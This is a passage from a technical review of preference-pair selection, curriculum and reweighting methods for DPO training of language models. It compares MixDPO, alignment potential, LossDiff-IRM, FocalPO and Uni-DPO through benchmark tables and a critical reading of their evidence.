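2. Continue with plain supervised training on the remaining 7,387 pairs, about 12% of the dataset, using only the chosen response of each.

The second-stage loss is the chosen response's negative log-likelihood per token, so it can't push that response's probability down. The table gives win rates in percent for MixDPO and other training methods, with GPT-4.1 as judge.

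| Model | Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None on preferences | 3.7 | 10.2 | 3.9 |
| | DPO | 9.4 | 16.8 | 20.4 |
| | SimPO | 6.8 | 14.0 | 20.2 |
| | Selective DPO | 8.9 | 30.4 | 20.5 |
| | MixDPO | 14.4 | 36.7 | 16.6 |
| Mistral 7B | None on preferences | 2.4 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| | DPO | 5.1 | 4.7 | 10.0 |
| | SimPO | 4.3 | 5.5 | 11.2 |
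| | Selective DPO | 3.9 | 5.5 | 10.2 |
| | MixDPO | 7.7 | 6.7 | 10.2 |

MixDPO has the best AlpacaEval 2 scores for both models. But on Arena-Hard, Llama scores almost 4 points lower with MixDPO than with DPO, and Mistral barely improves. Llama's raw and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differ by 22 points with MixDPO, about the same as with Selective DPO and three times as much as with DPO, so long answers probably account for much of the raw gain.

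The results with Meta's chat version of Llama 3 8B are more convincing. The length-controlled win rate was 29.5% with MixDPO, 24.7% with SimPO and 19.5% with DPO. MixDPO's raw win rate was lower, at 25.6%, so length doesn't explain the gain. GPT-4o mini supplied the ratings for this dataset, and using reward-model scores instead gave nearly the same length-controlled result.

The DPO scores in these comparisons come from models that the SimPO team trained and released, so training settings could explain part of the difference. An ablation with Llama 3 8B avoids this problem. Three runs shared the same DPO stage on the easier pairs. For the hardest pairs, one run continued with DPO, one switched to supervised training, and one stopped without using them. Switching gave the best length-controlled win rate and a raw win rate only slightly below the best. In this ablation, supervised training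 was therefore a better use of these near-ties than DPO or discarding them.

### Comparisons or just good answers?

The hard pairs may still not contain useful preferences. The second stage doesn't use the rejected response, so the comparison only determines which answer the model imitates. Even that choice may be arbitrary. The ratings shown in the paper are in steps of half a point, and if all of them are, a difference below 0.5 means an exact tie. In each of the five hardest pairs that Pang and colleagues print, the two responses have equal ratings.

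The gain must then come from briefly training the model to imitate reasonable answers after DPO. Answers from easy pairs, or even the rejected answers from hard pairs, might work just as well. Running the second stage on each of these would show whether they do.

The closest test of this question was designed to check robustness to rating errors. Pang and colleagues swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next-hardest tenth, so that the hardest received DPO and the next-hardest received supervised training. The length-controlled win rate fell from 14.4% to 8.7% and the raw win rate from 36.7% to 30.3%, almost exactly the scores of Selective DPO. Evidently, it matters which pairs go to which stage. But the swap changed both stages at once, so the drop could come from running DPO on the hardest pairs or from imitating a different set of answers.

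More imitation certainly isn't better. Pang and colleagues raised the rating threshold, which moved pairs from the DPO stage to the supervised one.

| Threshold | Pairs with supervised training | Length-controlled | Raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7,387 | 14.4 | 36.7 |
| 1 | 18,653 | 6.5 | 25.5 |
| 1.5 | 30,653 | 3.8 | 2.6 |

At a threshold of 1.5, half the dataset still received DPO, but Llama's length-controlled rate was no better than before preference training and its raw rate was much worse. Selective DPO also trains on half the pairs but has no supervised stage, and it did much better, so the supervised stage probably undid most of what DPO had achieved. Supervised training on every chosen response in UltraFeedback, with no DPO, left Llama at 0.3% and 1.7%. Many of those responses come from weak models, so they are poor examples to imitate at length.

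The results were just as sensitive to the choice of difficulty score. Llama 3 8B's length-controlled score was 7.1% when reward-model margins replaced the ratings and 8.8% when embedding distance did, both below plain DPO. Pang and colleagues compared the ratings with held-out losses but didn't run MixDPO on pairs classed as hard by a likelihood score.

### Truthfulness and maths

Pang and colleagues also argue that hard pairs should be kept because filtering them out can hurt DPO on tasks that test trustworthiness. They cite a paper comparing DPO with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. That paper's abstract covers dialogue and code generation but mentions neither difficult pairs nor truthfulness, so the citation is weak support.

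Their own TruthfulQA scores are better evidence, though mixed. Mistral scored 53.1% after DPO, 46.0% after Selective DPO and 52.1% after MixDPO. Llama scored 53.5%, 53.9% and 55.5%, in the same order. Gao and colleagues had found that Selective DPO scored lower than ordinary DPO on this benchmark for three of four models, so removing hard pairs seems to carry some risk to truthfulness, at least when it removes half the data.

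In maths, MixDPO may repair some of the harm from DPO. Mistral scored 38.5% on GSM8K before preference training, 30.5% after DPO and 38.5% after MixDPO. Razin and colleagues regard such losses as harmful displacement, because a maths problem has few correct answers and almost any shift of probability away from them does damage. However, every GSM8K score in Pang and colleagues' results is a multiple of half a percent, which suggests that the test had only 200 questions. Each score would then have a standard error of more than 3 points, and MixDPO beat DPO by only 1.5 points for Llama.

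## Are the best pairs neither the easiest nor the hardest?

Selective DPO and BeeS keep the pairs at the easy end of a ranking, while Qi and colleagues keep those at the hard end. Two other methods do neither. Huang and colleagues look for pairs that a reward model separates clearly but the language model doesn't yet. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the loss difference, discard the pairs at both extremes.

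### Alignment potential

Some researchers had improved models by choosing pairs with large external margins, and others by choosing pairs with small implicit margins. The two rules often give opposite verdicts on the same pair. Huang and colleagues combine them in a score called alignment potential, which they derive from the formula for DPO's ideal policy. Under that policy, a pair's implicit margin equals its true margin, the difference between the two true rewards. Until training reaches that point, the remaining distance is

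$$\Big| \big[r(y_c) - r(y_r)\big] - \big[\hat r(y_c) - \hat r(y_r)\big] \Big|$$

If the true margin is 4 and the implicit margin is 1, the model still has 3 to learn.

Huang and colleagues make two changes to this formula. DPO only pushes margins up, so a pair whose implicit margin is already too large has nothing left to teach. They therefore drop the outer absolute value, which gives such a pair a negative score. And since nobody knows the true rewards, they use a reward model's scores and take the absolute value of each margin:

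$$\text{alignment potential} = \big|r(y_c) - r(y_r)\big| - \big|\hat r(y_c) - \hat r(y_r)\big|$$

The absolute values guard against mistakes by the reward model. They lower the earlier pair's score from 11.7 to 0.7. That pair's prompt includes a film plot, a question about what Zulu soldiers are called, and an instruction to reply "No answer" if the plot doesn't contain the answer. The plot doesn't contain it, but the reward model preferred "Impis".

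In these experiments, taking the absolute value matters only for the implicit margin, because the reward model also chose the labels and the external margin is therefore never negative. If the labels came from another source, taking the absolute value of the external margin could do harm, because a pair would look clear even if the reward model scored the rejected response much higher. This could happen often, since Cho and colleagues' reward model scored the rejected response higher in 22.9% of the UltraFeedback pairs they checked.

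To test whether the absolute values help, Huang and colleagues selected the top tenth of a dataset with and without them and asked GPT-4 to judge 1,000 of the selected pairs. On both datasets they tried, GPT-4 agreed with the labels more often when the selection used absolute values.

### How beta tilts the ranking

Beta multiplies the implicit margin but not the external one, so it determines their relative weight. The next table shows the four pairs from earlier with invented external margins. Beta changes while the log-likelihoods stay fixed.

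| Pair | External margin | Implicit margin (beta 0.1) | Difference without absolute values (beta 0.1) | Alignment potential, beta 0.01 | Beta 0.1 | Beta 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (easy) | 5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 4.70 | 2.0 | −25 |
| B (ambiguous) | 3 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 2.99 | 2.9 | 2 |
| C (misranked) | 4 | −2.5 | 6.5 | 3.75 | 1.5 | −21 |
| D (fairly easy) | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.85 | 0.5 | −13 |

With a beta of 0.01, the pairs rank by external margin, and the easy pair A comes first. With a beta of 1, they rank by how small the implicit margin is. At beta values in between, B comes first because it has a fairly clear external margin and almost no implicit one. Without absolute values, C would come first.

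Huang and colleagues divide each margin by its standard deviation across the dataset and multiply the implicit margin by a weight. They consider five weights from 0.25 to 5 and mostly use 2.5 or 5. If the two margins are independent, the implicit margin accounts for 86% or 96% of the variation in the score with those two weights. Alignment potential, as they use it, therefore depends mostly on the language model.

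The implicit half of the alignment potential score uses the SimPO margin, because the DPO margin is zero for every pair before training. This half is therefore the absolute reference gap that Diwan and colleagues used, but they keep pairs with wide gaps, while alignment potential favours narrow ones. The derivation from DPO's optimum needs the ratio to a reference model and doesn't divide by length, so it doesn't cover this version.

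This substitution also makes the Zulu example less convincing. The correct response is a full sentence followed by "No answer", while the wrong one is a single word. The opening of a reply is often its least predictable part, so a one-word reply tends to have a low per-token likelihood. In the paper's Tabasco sauce example, the reply "1" also had a far lower per-token likelihood than a longer explanation. The language model may have given the right answer about Zulu soldiers a higher per-token likelihood just because it was longer.

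### Training on the top 40%

Huang and colleagues tested the score on pairs written by the models they were about to train, the chat versions of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The models answered UltraFeedback prompts, and the reward model ArmoRM labelled the answers. Training with SimPO on the top 40% of pairs by alignment potential, about 24,000 pairs, beat training on a random 40% and on pairs selected by either margin alone. The gains over random selection were 2.5 and 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate, and 4.7 and 7.1 points on Arena-Hard. Alignment potential also gave the best results when PairRM supplied the labels for Llama and when DPO replaced SimPO for Gemma.

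The random subsets make this a fairer test than several earlier ones. But alignment potential has a tunable weight, unlike either margin used alone. The weight was 1 for the PairRM dataset and 2.5 for the others. If benchmark results guided that choice, the comparison favours alignment potential.

Narrow gaps may have been useful here because one model wrote both responses in each pair, so a wide gap couldn't come from a difference in ability between two models, as it often does in UltraFeedback. The external margin can identify the clear pairs instead.

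Huang and colleagues also prove that always training on the pair with the largest remaining distance takes fewer than half as many updates as choosing pairs at random. In their simulation with ten possible responses, random choice took about six times as many updates. But the theorem uses the original distance with known true rewards, which ranks badly misranked pairs higher than the final score does. It also assumes that each response has its own parameter, so an update on one pair doesn't change the rewards of other responses. A language model's parameters affect every response, and the value of a pair depends largely on what it teaches the model about other prompts.

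### Letting the model write new prompts

In a second set of experiments, Huang and colleagues used a method called eva, in which a model generates its own training material:

1. The model writes five responses to each of 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and ArmoRM picks the best and worst.
2. The model rewrites the prompts, for example by adding a constraint or asking for more reasoning, and makes pairs for the new prompts in the same way.
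3. A score selects 10,000 of the new pairs, and the model trains on these together with the original 10,000.

Eva itself uses the external margin as its score. The Eva paper also compares this with adding 10,000 ordinary UltraFeedback prompts instead of rewritten ones. The table gives win rates on Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) and AlpacaEval 2 (raw), in that order.

| Model and loss | First 10,000 pairs only | Plus ordinary prompts | Plus rewritten prompts, by external margin | Plus rewritten prompts, by alignment potential |
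|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 23.6 / 29.8 / 28.3 | 35.0 / 42.7 / 41.7 | 31.4 / 40.0 / 40.7 | 35.4 / 42.8 / 45.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, DPO | 46.0 / 54.0 / 46.1 | 56.4 / 62.6 / 62.2 | 56.0 / 63.3 / 62.1 | 56.6 / 63.9 / 64.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, SimPO | 24.2 / 28.5 / 26.2 | 28.5 / 35.8 / 32.8 | 32.6 / 41.1 / 39.9 | 34.6 / 43.8 / 42.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, SimPO | 45.2 / 56.9 / 43.8 | 53.5 / 66.4 / 64.6 | 61.0 / 66.8 / 66.9 | 60.9 / 66.9 / 68.3 |

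Alignment potential gives the best result in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but some of its leads are small. With DPO, it beats 10,000 ordinary prompts by only 0.2 and 1.3 points on the length-controlled win rate and by less than half a point on Arena-Hard. Its raw win rate rises by more than 2 points for both models, so longer answers probably explain part of the improvement. Llama gains much more with SimPO, 8 points on the length-controlled win rate and 6 on Arena-Hard. The table doesn't include a random selection from the rewritten prompts, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from rewriting and how much from selection.

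Selecting the original prompts before rewriting them worked less well. In three of the four settings, ordinary prompts gave a better length-controlled win rate than prompts selected by alignment potential. The score applies to a pair, and rewriting the pair's prompt produces new responses with new margins.

In a larger test with Gemma and SimPO, training on 30,000 selected pairs gave a length-controlled win rate 2.3 points higher and an Arena-Hard score 3.4 points higher than training on roughly 60,000 pairs from the full set of UltraFeedback prompts, though generating and scoring the candidates took extra work.

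### What an influence function measures

Alignment potential estimates how much a model has left to learn from a pair. Zhang and colleagues ask whether learning from that pair also helps with other pairs. One could find out by training the model with and without the pair and comparing the two losses on a validation set. Doing this for 5,000 pairs would take 5,001 training runs.

An influence function estimates the answer from gradients. In its full form, it multiplies the gradient of the validation loss, the inverse of a matrix that describes how the training loss curves, and the gradient of the loss on the pair. The matrix is far too large to invert for a language model, so Zhang and colleagues leave it out:

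$$\text{influence} \approx \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}} \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}$$

Suppose a model has two parameters and the validation gradient is (2, 1). A pair with gradient (1, 0) has an influence of 2, so a training step of size 0.01 on it lowers the validation loss by about 0.02. A pair with gradient (−1, 1) has an influence of −1, so a step of the same size on it raises the validation loss by about 0.01. These estimates hold only for small steps from the model's current parameters.

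### Why the middle third trained best

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the pairs with the highest influence are the best to train on, using two small models, Qwen3 0.6B and Llama 3.2 1B. They trained each model with DPO on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs for five epochs. After every epoch, they used 3,000 other pairs to compute the influence of each training pair, divided the training pairs into thirds by influence, and continued training separately on each third. They tracked the loss and the average margin on 300 test pairs.

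Training on the third of pairs with the lowest influence made the models worse, raising the test loss and pushing the average margin below zero. With the highest third, the test loss fell at first and then rose, although the average margin kept growing. Only the middle third steadily lowered the loss while raising the margin. Overlapping splits of 60% gave the same pattern.

The loss and the average margin can rise together if the margin grows a lot on a few pairs and shrinks a little on most. Suppose four test pairs each have a margin of 1, for an average loss of 0.31. If one margin grows to 10 and the other three fall to −1, the average margin rises to 1.75, but the average loss triples to 0.98. Zhang and colleagues interpret this pattern as overfitting to a narrow set of preferences.

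They blame the validation labels, which reflect GPT-4's judgement and include errors. The pairs with the highest measured influence would then be the ones that best fit those errors. They show mathematically that noisy labels weaken the correlation between measured and true influence. But under their assumptions the correlation stays positive, so the pairs with the highest measured influence should still be the best on average. Noise alone therefore can't explain why the top third is worse than the middle, though it does explain why the top third is less good than it looks.

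Another possible reason is that influence describes a single small step, and the highest-influence pairs may push the model in much the same direction, so that many steps on them go too far. The middle third may also contain many pairs the model has already learned. Zhang and colleagues point out that such pairs have close to zero weight in the DPO gradient, and therefore close to zero influence. Training on them changes the model slowly, which could look like stability. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and its test set has only 300 pairs.

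The correlation between influence and implicit margin in the Llama model was 0.67 at an early checkpoint but had fallen to 0.06 after five epochs, so influence is a limited way to compare easy and hard pairs. Pairs with large margins may move the model in a useful direction early on, but they have little influence once the model has learned them.

### How LossDiff-IRM selects pairs

Computing influences took about 10 hours for 5,000 pairs with the 1-billion-parameter model, so Zhang and colleagues use the loss difference and the implicit margin instead. The loss difference would be proportional to influence if the auxiliary model were one small step away from the current model along the validation gradient. In practice the auxiliary model trains for much longer, but the correlation between loss difference and influence still reached 0.77 for Qwen3 0.6B.

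The combined method is called LossDiff-IRM, where IRM stands for implicit reward margin. It works as follows:

1. Prepare the two models that the loss difference needs, by warming up the model on four fifths of the data and training the auxiliary model on the rest. For UltraFeedback, these parts contain 48,908 and 12,227 pairs.
2. Compute the loss difference and the implicit margin of every training pair.
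3. Remove the top and bottom tenth by each score, and keep the pairs that survive both cuts.
4. Train the model on these pairs for two epochs.

The two scores make different mistakes, so combining them should bring the selection closer to the influence-based one. At the first checkpoint, the combined selection shared 77 to 78% of its pairs with the influence-based selection, compared with 67 to 70% for either score alone. On Pythia 410M, which is small enough to compute exact influences for the whole dataset, selecting pairs by exact influence gave a win rate of 86.2% on AlpacaEval, and LossDiff-IRM gave 85.2%.

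This rule is very different from keeping only the middle third, because it removes only the extremes and leaves most of the fairly easy and fairly hard pairs. Trimming a tenth from each end of two rankings removes at most 40% of the pairs, which leaves at least 60%. Zhang and colleagues kept only 52% and 56% for their two smallest models, so they must have used stricter cuts for those.

Scoring 5,000 pairs takes 5 minutes, while scoring all 48,908 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama takes 2 hours and 14 minutes. The method doesn't save training time either. It uses one epoch for the warm-up, one for the auxiliary model, and two on 64% of the pairs, which together process about a quarter more pairs than two epochs on the full dataset.

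### Results with 52 to 64% of the data

The table shows each model's win rate on AlpacaEval prompts after DPO, against the same model before DPO. The GPT-4 and reward-model columns show results from training on pairs with large external margins. The last three columns show results from training on pairs in the middle of the range for implicit margin, loss difference, or both.

| Model | All pairs | Random | GPT-4 scores | Reward model | Implicit margin | Loss difference | Both |
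|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.4 | 75.9 | 81.1 | 83.8 | 77.3 | 84.4 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 63.9 | 64.1 | 63.8 | 69.4 | 63.9 | 68.1 | 71.5 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 67.1 | 64.0 | 67.1 | 70.9 | 72.4 | 72.4 | 76.0 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 66.2 | 68.2 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 74.4 | 75.8 | 76.4 |
| Pythia 410M | 73.5 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 80.6 | 83.0 | 82.2 | 85.2 |

LossDiff-IRM scores highest for every model, 8 to 12 points above training on all pairs and 2 to 6 points above the best external margin. Results are similar with SLiC, a loss that stops increasing a pair's margin once it reaches 1. Across both losses and three sets of prompts, the average gain over the full dataset is about 9 points, which Zhang and colleagues report as a relative increase of 13.58%.

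The implicit margin results are the most relevant to ranking pairs by likelihood. Removing both tails of the margin helped the three Pythia models by 5 to 10 points but did not help the two 8-billion-parameter models. Most of the improvement in those two came from the loss difference, which depends on validation labels. Adding the margin to the loss difference raised scores by about 3 more points, but it also removed more pairs.

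Random variation could account for some of these differences. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama on the training and validation pairs together, it scored 73.2%, about 5 points below its score on the training pairs alone, even though the training pairs made up four fifths of the combined data. Qwen scored 67.8% when trained only on the validation pairs, so a much smaller dataset chosen without regard to likelihood produced half the gain of LossDiff-IRM. The consistency across five models and two losses is therefore better evidence than any single result.

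The judges were Qwen3 32B for the larger models and GLM-4-Plus for Pythia. The paper calls the win rates length-controlled, but the control is a 512-token limit and an instruction to the judge to ignore length, rather than the regression AlpacaEval 2 uses. Longer answers may therefore still have an advantage.

### The pairs it drops

Zhang and colleagues trained on the discarded pairs alone to check whether they were of little value. With DPO, Llama's AlpacaEval win rate was 61.2%, compared with 78.4% for all pairs and 87.1% for the selected ones. Qwen's was 58.3%, compared with 63.9% and 71.5%. The smaller number of pairs doesn't explain this, because training on the even smaller validation set gave 73.3% for Llama and 67.8% for Qwen.

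Still, training on the dropped pairs improved on the starting model in 11 of 12 comparisons across the two models, two losses and three sets of prompts, so these pairs aren't simply harmful. They include very easy pairs, badly misranked pairs, and pairs with an extreme loss difference in either direction, so the result doesn't show which kind is least useful.

Whether the best pairs are neither the easiest nor the hardest remains partly open, because Zhang and colleagues always trimmed both ends equally. As they increased the cuts from 0 to 30%, performance first rose and then fell. Removing only the lowest-scoring pairs might have produced equally large gains, which would be consistent with Gao and colleagues' findings. Trimming each end separately would show whether the easiest pairs also need to be removed.

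A test with corrupted validation labels also raises doubts about how much the validation set contributes. With 40% of the labels reversed, the correct and reversed labels largely cancel, yet LossDiff-IRM reached 80.4% for Llama and 68.4% for Qwen, higher than the scores from training on all pairs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that pairs in the middle are less sensitive to such noise. Part of the gain could also come from removing outliers of any kind.

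### Does a pair's value depend on the model?

Zhang and colleagues (ICLR, April 2026) argue that a pair can help one model and harm another. The pairs that LossDiff-IRM selected for their five models overlapped more within the Pythia family than between families. Selecting pairs by GPT-4's scores, without regard to the model, raised Llama's AlpacaEval win rate by almost 3 points but left Qwen's unchanged.

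The overlap is suggestive, but it should be compared with the overlap expected by chance and the overlap between repeated runs of the same model. Random selections that keep 52 to 64% of a dataset already share more than half their pairs. Two training runs of the same model might select different pairs, since the loss difference depends on two separate runs. Only disagreement beyond what repeated runs produce would show a real difference between models.

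Different models can also have different pairs selected for them even if they share the stable order of difficulty that Gao and colleagues found. Two models may learn pairs in nearly the same order while a given pair is useful to one and already familiar to the other. Training a model on pairs chosen for a different model is a more direct test, and Gao and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter Qwen gained less from a smaller model's ranking than from its own. This result supports a weaker claim than Zhang and colleagues make: a pair's value depends somewhat on the model, but a selection made for one model can still help another.

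### Choosing between the two methods

Zhang and colleagues also compared LossDiff-IRM with alignment potential, which did better in only one of 16 columns of results. This favours LossDiff-IRM on UltraFeedback, but the conditions suited it. UltraFeedback's pairs come from other models and use GPT-4's labels, whereas Huang and colleagues developed alignment potential on pairs that the trained model generated and the reward model labelled. On UltraFeedback, the absolute external margin can also promote pairs in which the reward model scores the rejected response higher.

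Both methods need more than the model's likelihoods. Alignment potential needs a reward model to score both responses and a weight to balance the two margins. A developer who already uses a reward model to label self-generated pairs only has to compute the log-likelihoods in addition. LossDiff-IRM needs no reward model, but it needs a validation set with preference labels the developer trusts, two preliminary training runs and a choice of cut-offs. It is therefore better suited to a finished dataset that has labels but no scores.

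## Is it better to reorder or reweight pairs than to discard them?

A filter gives every pair a fixed weight of one or zero. Developers can instead keep all the pairs and change when the model trains on each one, or how much each one counts. A curriculum sets the order of training, usually from easy pairs to hard ones. Reweighting multiplies each pair's loss by a number that can change as the model learns. Either method could use a pair that is too hard at the start of training but useful later, whereas a filter would remove it permanently.

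### How a score goes out of date

The table below shows one training run for an invented pair, with a beta of 0.1. The reference model gives the chosen response a log-likelihood of −120 and the rejected response a log-likelihood of −110.

| Training step | Chosen: policy | Rejected: policy | Implicit margin | Weight in the DPO gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −122 | −102 | −1.0 | 0.73 |
| 300 | −118 | −113 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
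| 600 | −112 | −132 | 3.0 | 0.05 |

A filter that scored the pair at step 100 would drop it as misranked, but the pair is close to ambiguous at step 300 and as easy as pair A by step 600. DPO's weight for the pair changes with the current margin, while a list made at step 100 stays fixed.

A ranking of pairs made before training stays accurate if all the margins rise together. Gao and colleagues found that models learn pairs in a stable order, which suggests that a ranking made in advance can be good enough for a curriculum. But such a ranking doesn't show which pairs the model is just about able to learn at a given moment.

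The same distinction appears in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method in which a model answers each prompt several times and learns from how the answers compare. In *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, Li, Chen and Lu (2026) tracked 1,495 school maths problems through training. The overall difficulty ranking stayed fairly stable, but many problems moved between difficulty bands. Averaged over three seeds, accuracy was 64.5% when training stayed on problems of medium difficulty, 65.9% when it moved on to somewhat harder ones, and 64.1% when it went further. The study grades individual prompts by how often the model solves them, so a hard item can't simply be two equally good answers, as a hard preference pair can.

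### Curricula over preference pairs

An early curriculum for DPO was Curry-DPO, which Pattnaik and colleagues proposed in 2024. As *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes it, a judge ranks four responses to each prompt, and the best one is the chosen response in three pairs. The model trains in three stages:

1. the best response against the worst (easy)
2. the best against the third-best (medium)
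3. the best against the second-best (hard)

After each stage, the trained policy becomes the reference model for the next. This resets every implicit margin to zero, so all pairs start the new stage with a weight of 0.5. It also lets the policy move further from the original model, because each stage penalises only the distance from the previous stage's policy.

Curry-DPO ranks pairs by difficulty only within each prompt, so the model can train on a pair with a small score gap before one with a larger gap. If the four responses to one prompt score 5, 4, 3 and 1, its hard pair differs by a full point. If those to another score 3.5, 3, 3 and 3, its easy pair differs by only half a point, yet the model trains on that easy pair before the first prompt's hard pair. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* instead puts all pairs in a single order, based on how difficult they are for the model.

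Pattnaik and colleagues also tried a variant that orders pairs by log-probability. On UltraFeedback, the response to which the model assigns higher probability is often the one labeled worse, so ordering by the signed gap in log-probability would leave many pairs with clearly different ratings until the end.

Curry-DPO differs from ordinary DPO in the number of pairs per prompt, their order and the changing reference model, so a higher score wouldn't show that the order helped. The right control would use the same pairs and reference updates but shuffle the pairs. Gao and colleagues did isolate the order in their experiments, and found that easy pairs worked about as well shuffled as sorted.

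A curriculum can also implicitly reweight pairs. Many training recipes reduce the learning rate towards the end of a run, so the pairs that come last produce smaller updates. MixDPO, from *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, goes further by changing the loss for the hardest pairs.

Curricula have had more success in image generation. Croitoru, Hondru and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum-DPO++*, sort pairs of images by how far apart a reward model ranks the two images. They also start with only some of the model's layers trainable and unlock more as the pairs get harder, because a model with too much capacity may overfit the easy pairs. This beat their earlier method, which used only the order, on nine benchmarks. The result supports matching capacity to difficulty, but it is little evidence about whether a language model should train on its hardest pairs.

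### Two weightings that pull in opposite directions

DPO gives misranked pairs the most weight, yet Chen and colleagues found that it seldom corrects them. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, conclude that the weight would be better spent on pairs the model already ranks correctly. With $p = \sigma(\text{margin})$ as before, their loss and the resulting weight in the gradient are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FocalPO}} = -p^{\gamma} \log p, \qquad \text{weight} = p^{\gamma}(1-p)(1 + \gamma \log p)$$

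They set $\gamma$ to 0.05. With $\gamma = 0$, the method is ordinary DPO. They derived the factor $p^\gamma$ as an approximation to $(1-p)^{-\gamma}$ because the original factor often made the gradients invalid in training. The original increases the weight of correctly ranked pairs, while the replacement leaves their weight almost unchanged and reduces the weight of misranked ones.

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Uni-DPO*, reduce the weight of pairs the model has already learned. They adapt focal loss, a method from object detection that concentrates training on the examples a model gets wrong. They also want to favour pairs with a clear difference in quality, so they multiply the DPO loss by two weights:

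$$w_{\text{quality}} = \sigma\big(0.7\,(S_c - S_r)\big), \qquad w_{\text{performance}} = \big[1 - \sigma(\beta g - \tau)\big]^{3}$$

Here $S_c$ and $S_r$ are the judge's scores for the chosen and rejected responses, $g$ is the policy's per-token log-likelihood gap, and $\tau$ is a threshold, set to 0.8 in the main Llama 3 experiment. The DPO margin in the loss is also per token. A small extra term raises the likelihood of well-rated chosen responses that have become less probable than they were under the reference model.

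The case for weighting quality and difficulty separately is that they are nearly unrelated. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the judge's score difference and a trained Qwen2.5 7B model's implicit margin had a rank correlation of only 0.08.

$w_{\text{performance}}$ uses the policy's own gap, so a pair keeps a high weight until the policy ranks it correctly by some margin. This counters the premature satisfaction that Yuan and colleagues describe in ordinary DPO.

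### The same three margins under each formula

The next table gives the gradient weights for three of the earlier pairs. For Uni-DPO, it omits the quality weight and assumes that the reference model assigns both responses the same per-token likelihood, so $\beta g$ equals the per-token margin.

| Pair | Margin | DPO | FocalPO | Uni-DPO without the quality weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (easy) | 3.0 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.0002 |
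| B (ambiguous) | 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| C (misranked) | −2.5 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 1.08 |

All three formulas give the misranked pair, C, the most weight. Its weight is about 1.9 times B's under DPO, 1.6 times under FocalPO and 3.2 times under Uni-DPO. FocalPO therefore reduces DPO's emphasis on misranked pairs without reversing it. Liu and colleagues write that FocalPO's weight is highest for margins near zero, but under their gradient formula it peaks at about −2.2. It would peak at zero if $\gamma$ were about 0.4.

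FocalPO's effect also depends on beta. For Mistral 7B, Liu and colleagues use a beta of 0.01, so a pair reaches a margin of −2.5 only if its log-likelihood gap moves by 250 in the wrong direction. Between margins of −0.4 and 0.4, FocalPO multiplies DPO's weights by 0.91 to 0.95, which hardly changes how much one pair counts relative to another.

Uni-DPO almost removes the easy pair, whose weight is about one two-thousandth of B's. The quality weight varies much less, from 0.5 for a tie to 0.94 for a difference of 4 points, the largest possible with scores from 1 to 5. Even if C is a tie and B has that maximum difference, C counts more, with a weight of 0.54 compared with 0.31 for B.

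This is a risk if C's label is wrong. The quality weight could reduce the effect of the error if an independent judge supplied the scores. A judge who scored the rejected response 4 points higher would reduce C's weight to 0.06. But in UltraFeedback the same scores also determine the labels, so the chosen response never scores below the rejected one and the quality weight never falls below 0.5.

### What the weightings achieved

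The table shows win rates, in percent, on AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled, then raw) and Arena-Hard. The first two rows come from Liu and colleagues and the rest from Peng and colleagues, who used different baselines.

| Model | DPO | SimPO | New weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, FocalPO | 20.6 / 18.6 / 16.4 | 21.5 / 21.4 / 17.0 | 22.5 / 20.1 / 17.1 |
| Llama 3 8B chat, FocalPO | 48.2 / 47.5 / 33.1 | 53.7 / 47.5 / 33.8 | 54.7 / 49.8 / 34.6 |
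| Llama 3 8B base, Uni-DPO | 15.5 / 13.3 / 15.9 | 19.4 / 18.1 / 23.4 | 23.8 / 20.5 / 23.9 |
| Llama 3 8B chat, Uni-DPO | 43.7 / 41.7 / 32.6 | 44.7 / 40.4 / 33.8 | 47.2 / 44.2 / 37.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B chat, Uni-DPO | – | 53.2 / 48.0 / 59.1 | 54.7 / 52.7 / 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Uni-DPO | – | 20.9 / 18.4 / 39.5 | 25.8 / 24.7 / 43.5 |

Both weightings beat DPO in every available comparison, even though they change its weights in opposite directions. FocalPO's clearest gain over DPO is 6.5 points in length-controlled win rate for the Llama chat model. Longer answers can't explain this gain, because the raw win rate rose by less. FocalPO leads SimPO by a point or less on both the length-controlled rate and Arena-Hard, and differences that small could easily be chance.

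Liu and colleagues also tested the opposite emphasis by multiplying the loss by $1-p$, which did worse than DPO. The comparison is uneven because this factor reduces pair A's weight to about a tenth of its DPO value, while FocalPO reduces C's by less than a quarter. Peng and colleagues found that a direct focal weight of this form caused large spikes in the gradient, and they added length normalisation and the fixed threshold to prevent them. Instability may therefore explain some of the poor result.

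In Uni-DPO, the performance weight accounts for only part of the gain. Removing it lowered the length-controlled win rate by 1.7 points for the base Llama model and 3.0 for the chat model. Removing the quality weight lowered it by 4.1 and 2.5 points. Without length normalisation, the base model's win rate fell to 5.2%, slightly below its score before preference training. Peng and colleagues' main ablation has no run that keeps length normalisation but drops both weights, so it doesn't show how much the two weights together improve on length-normalised DPO.

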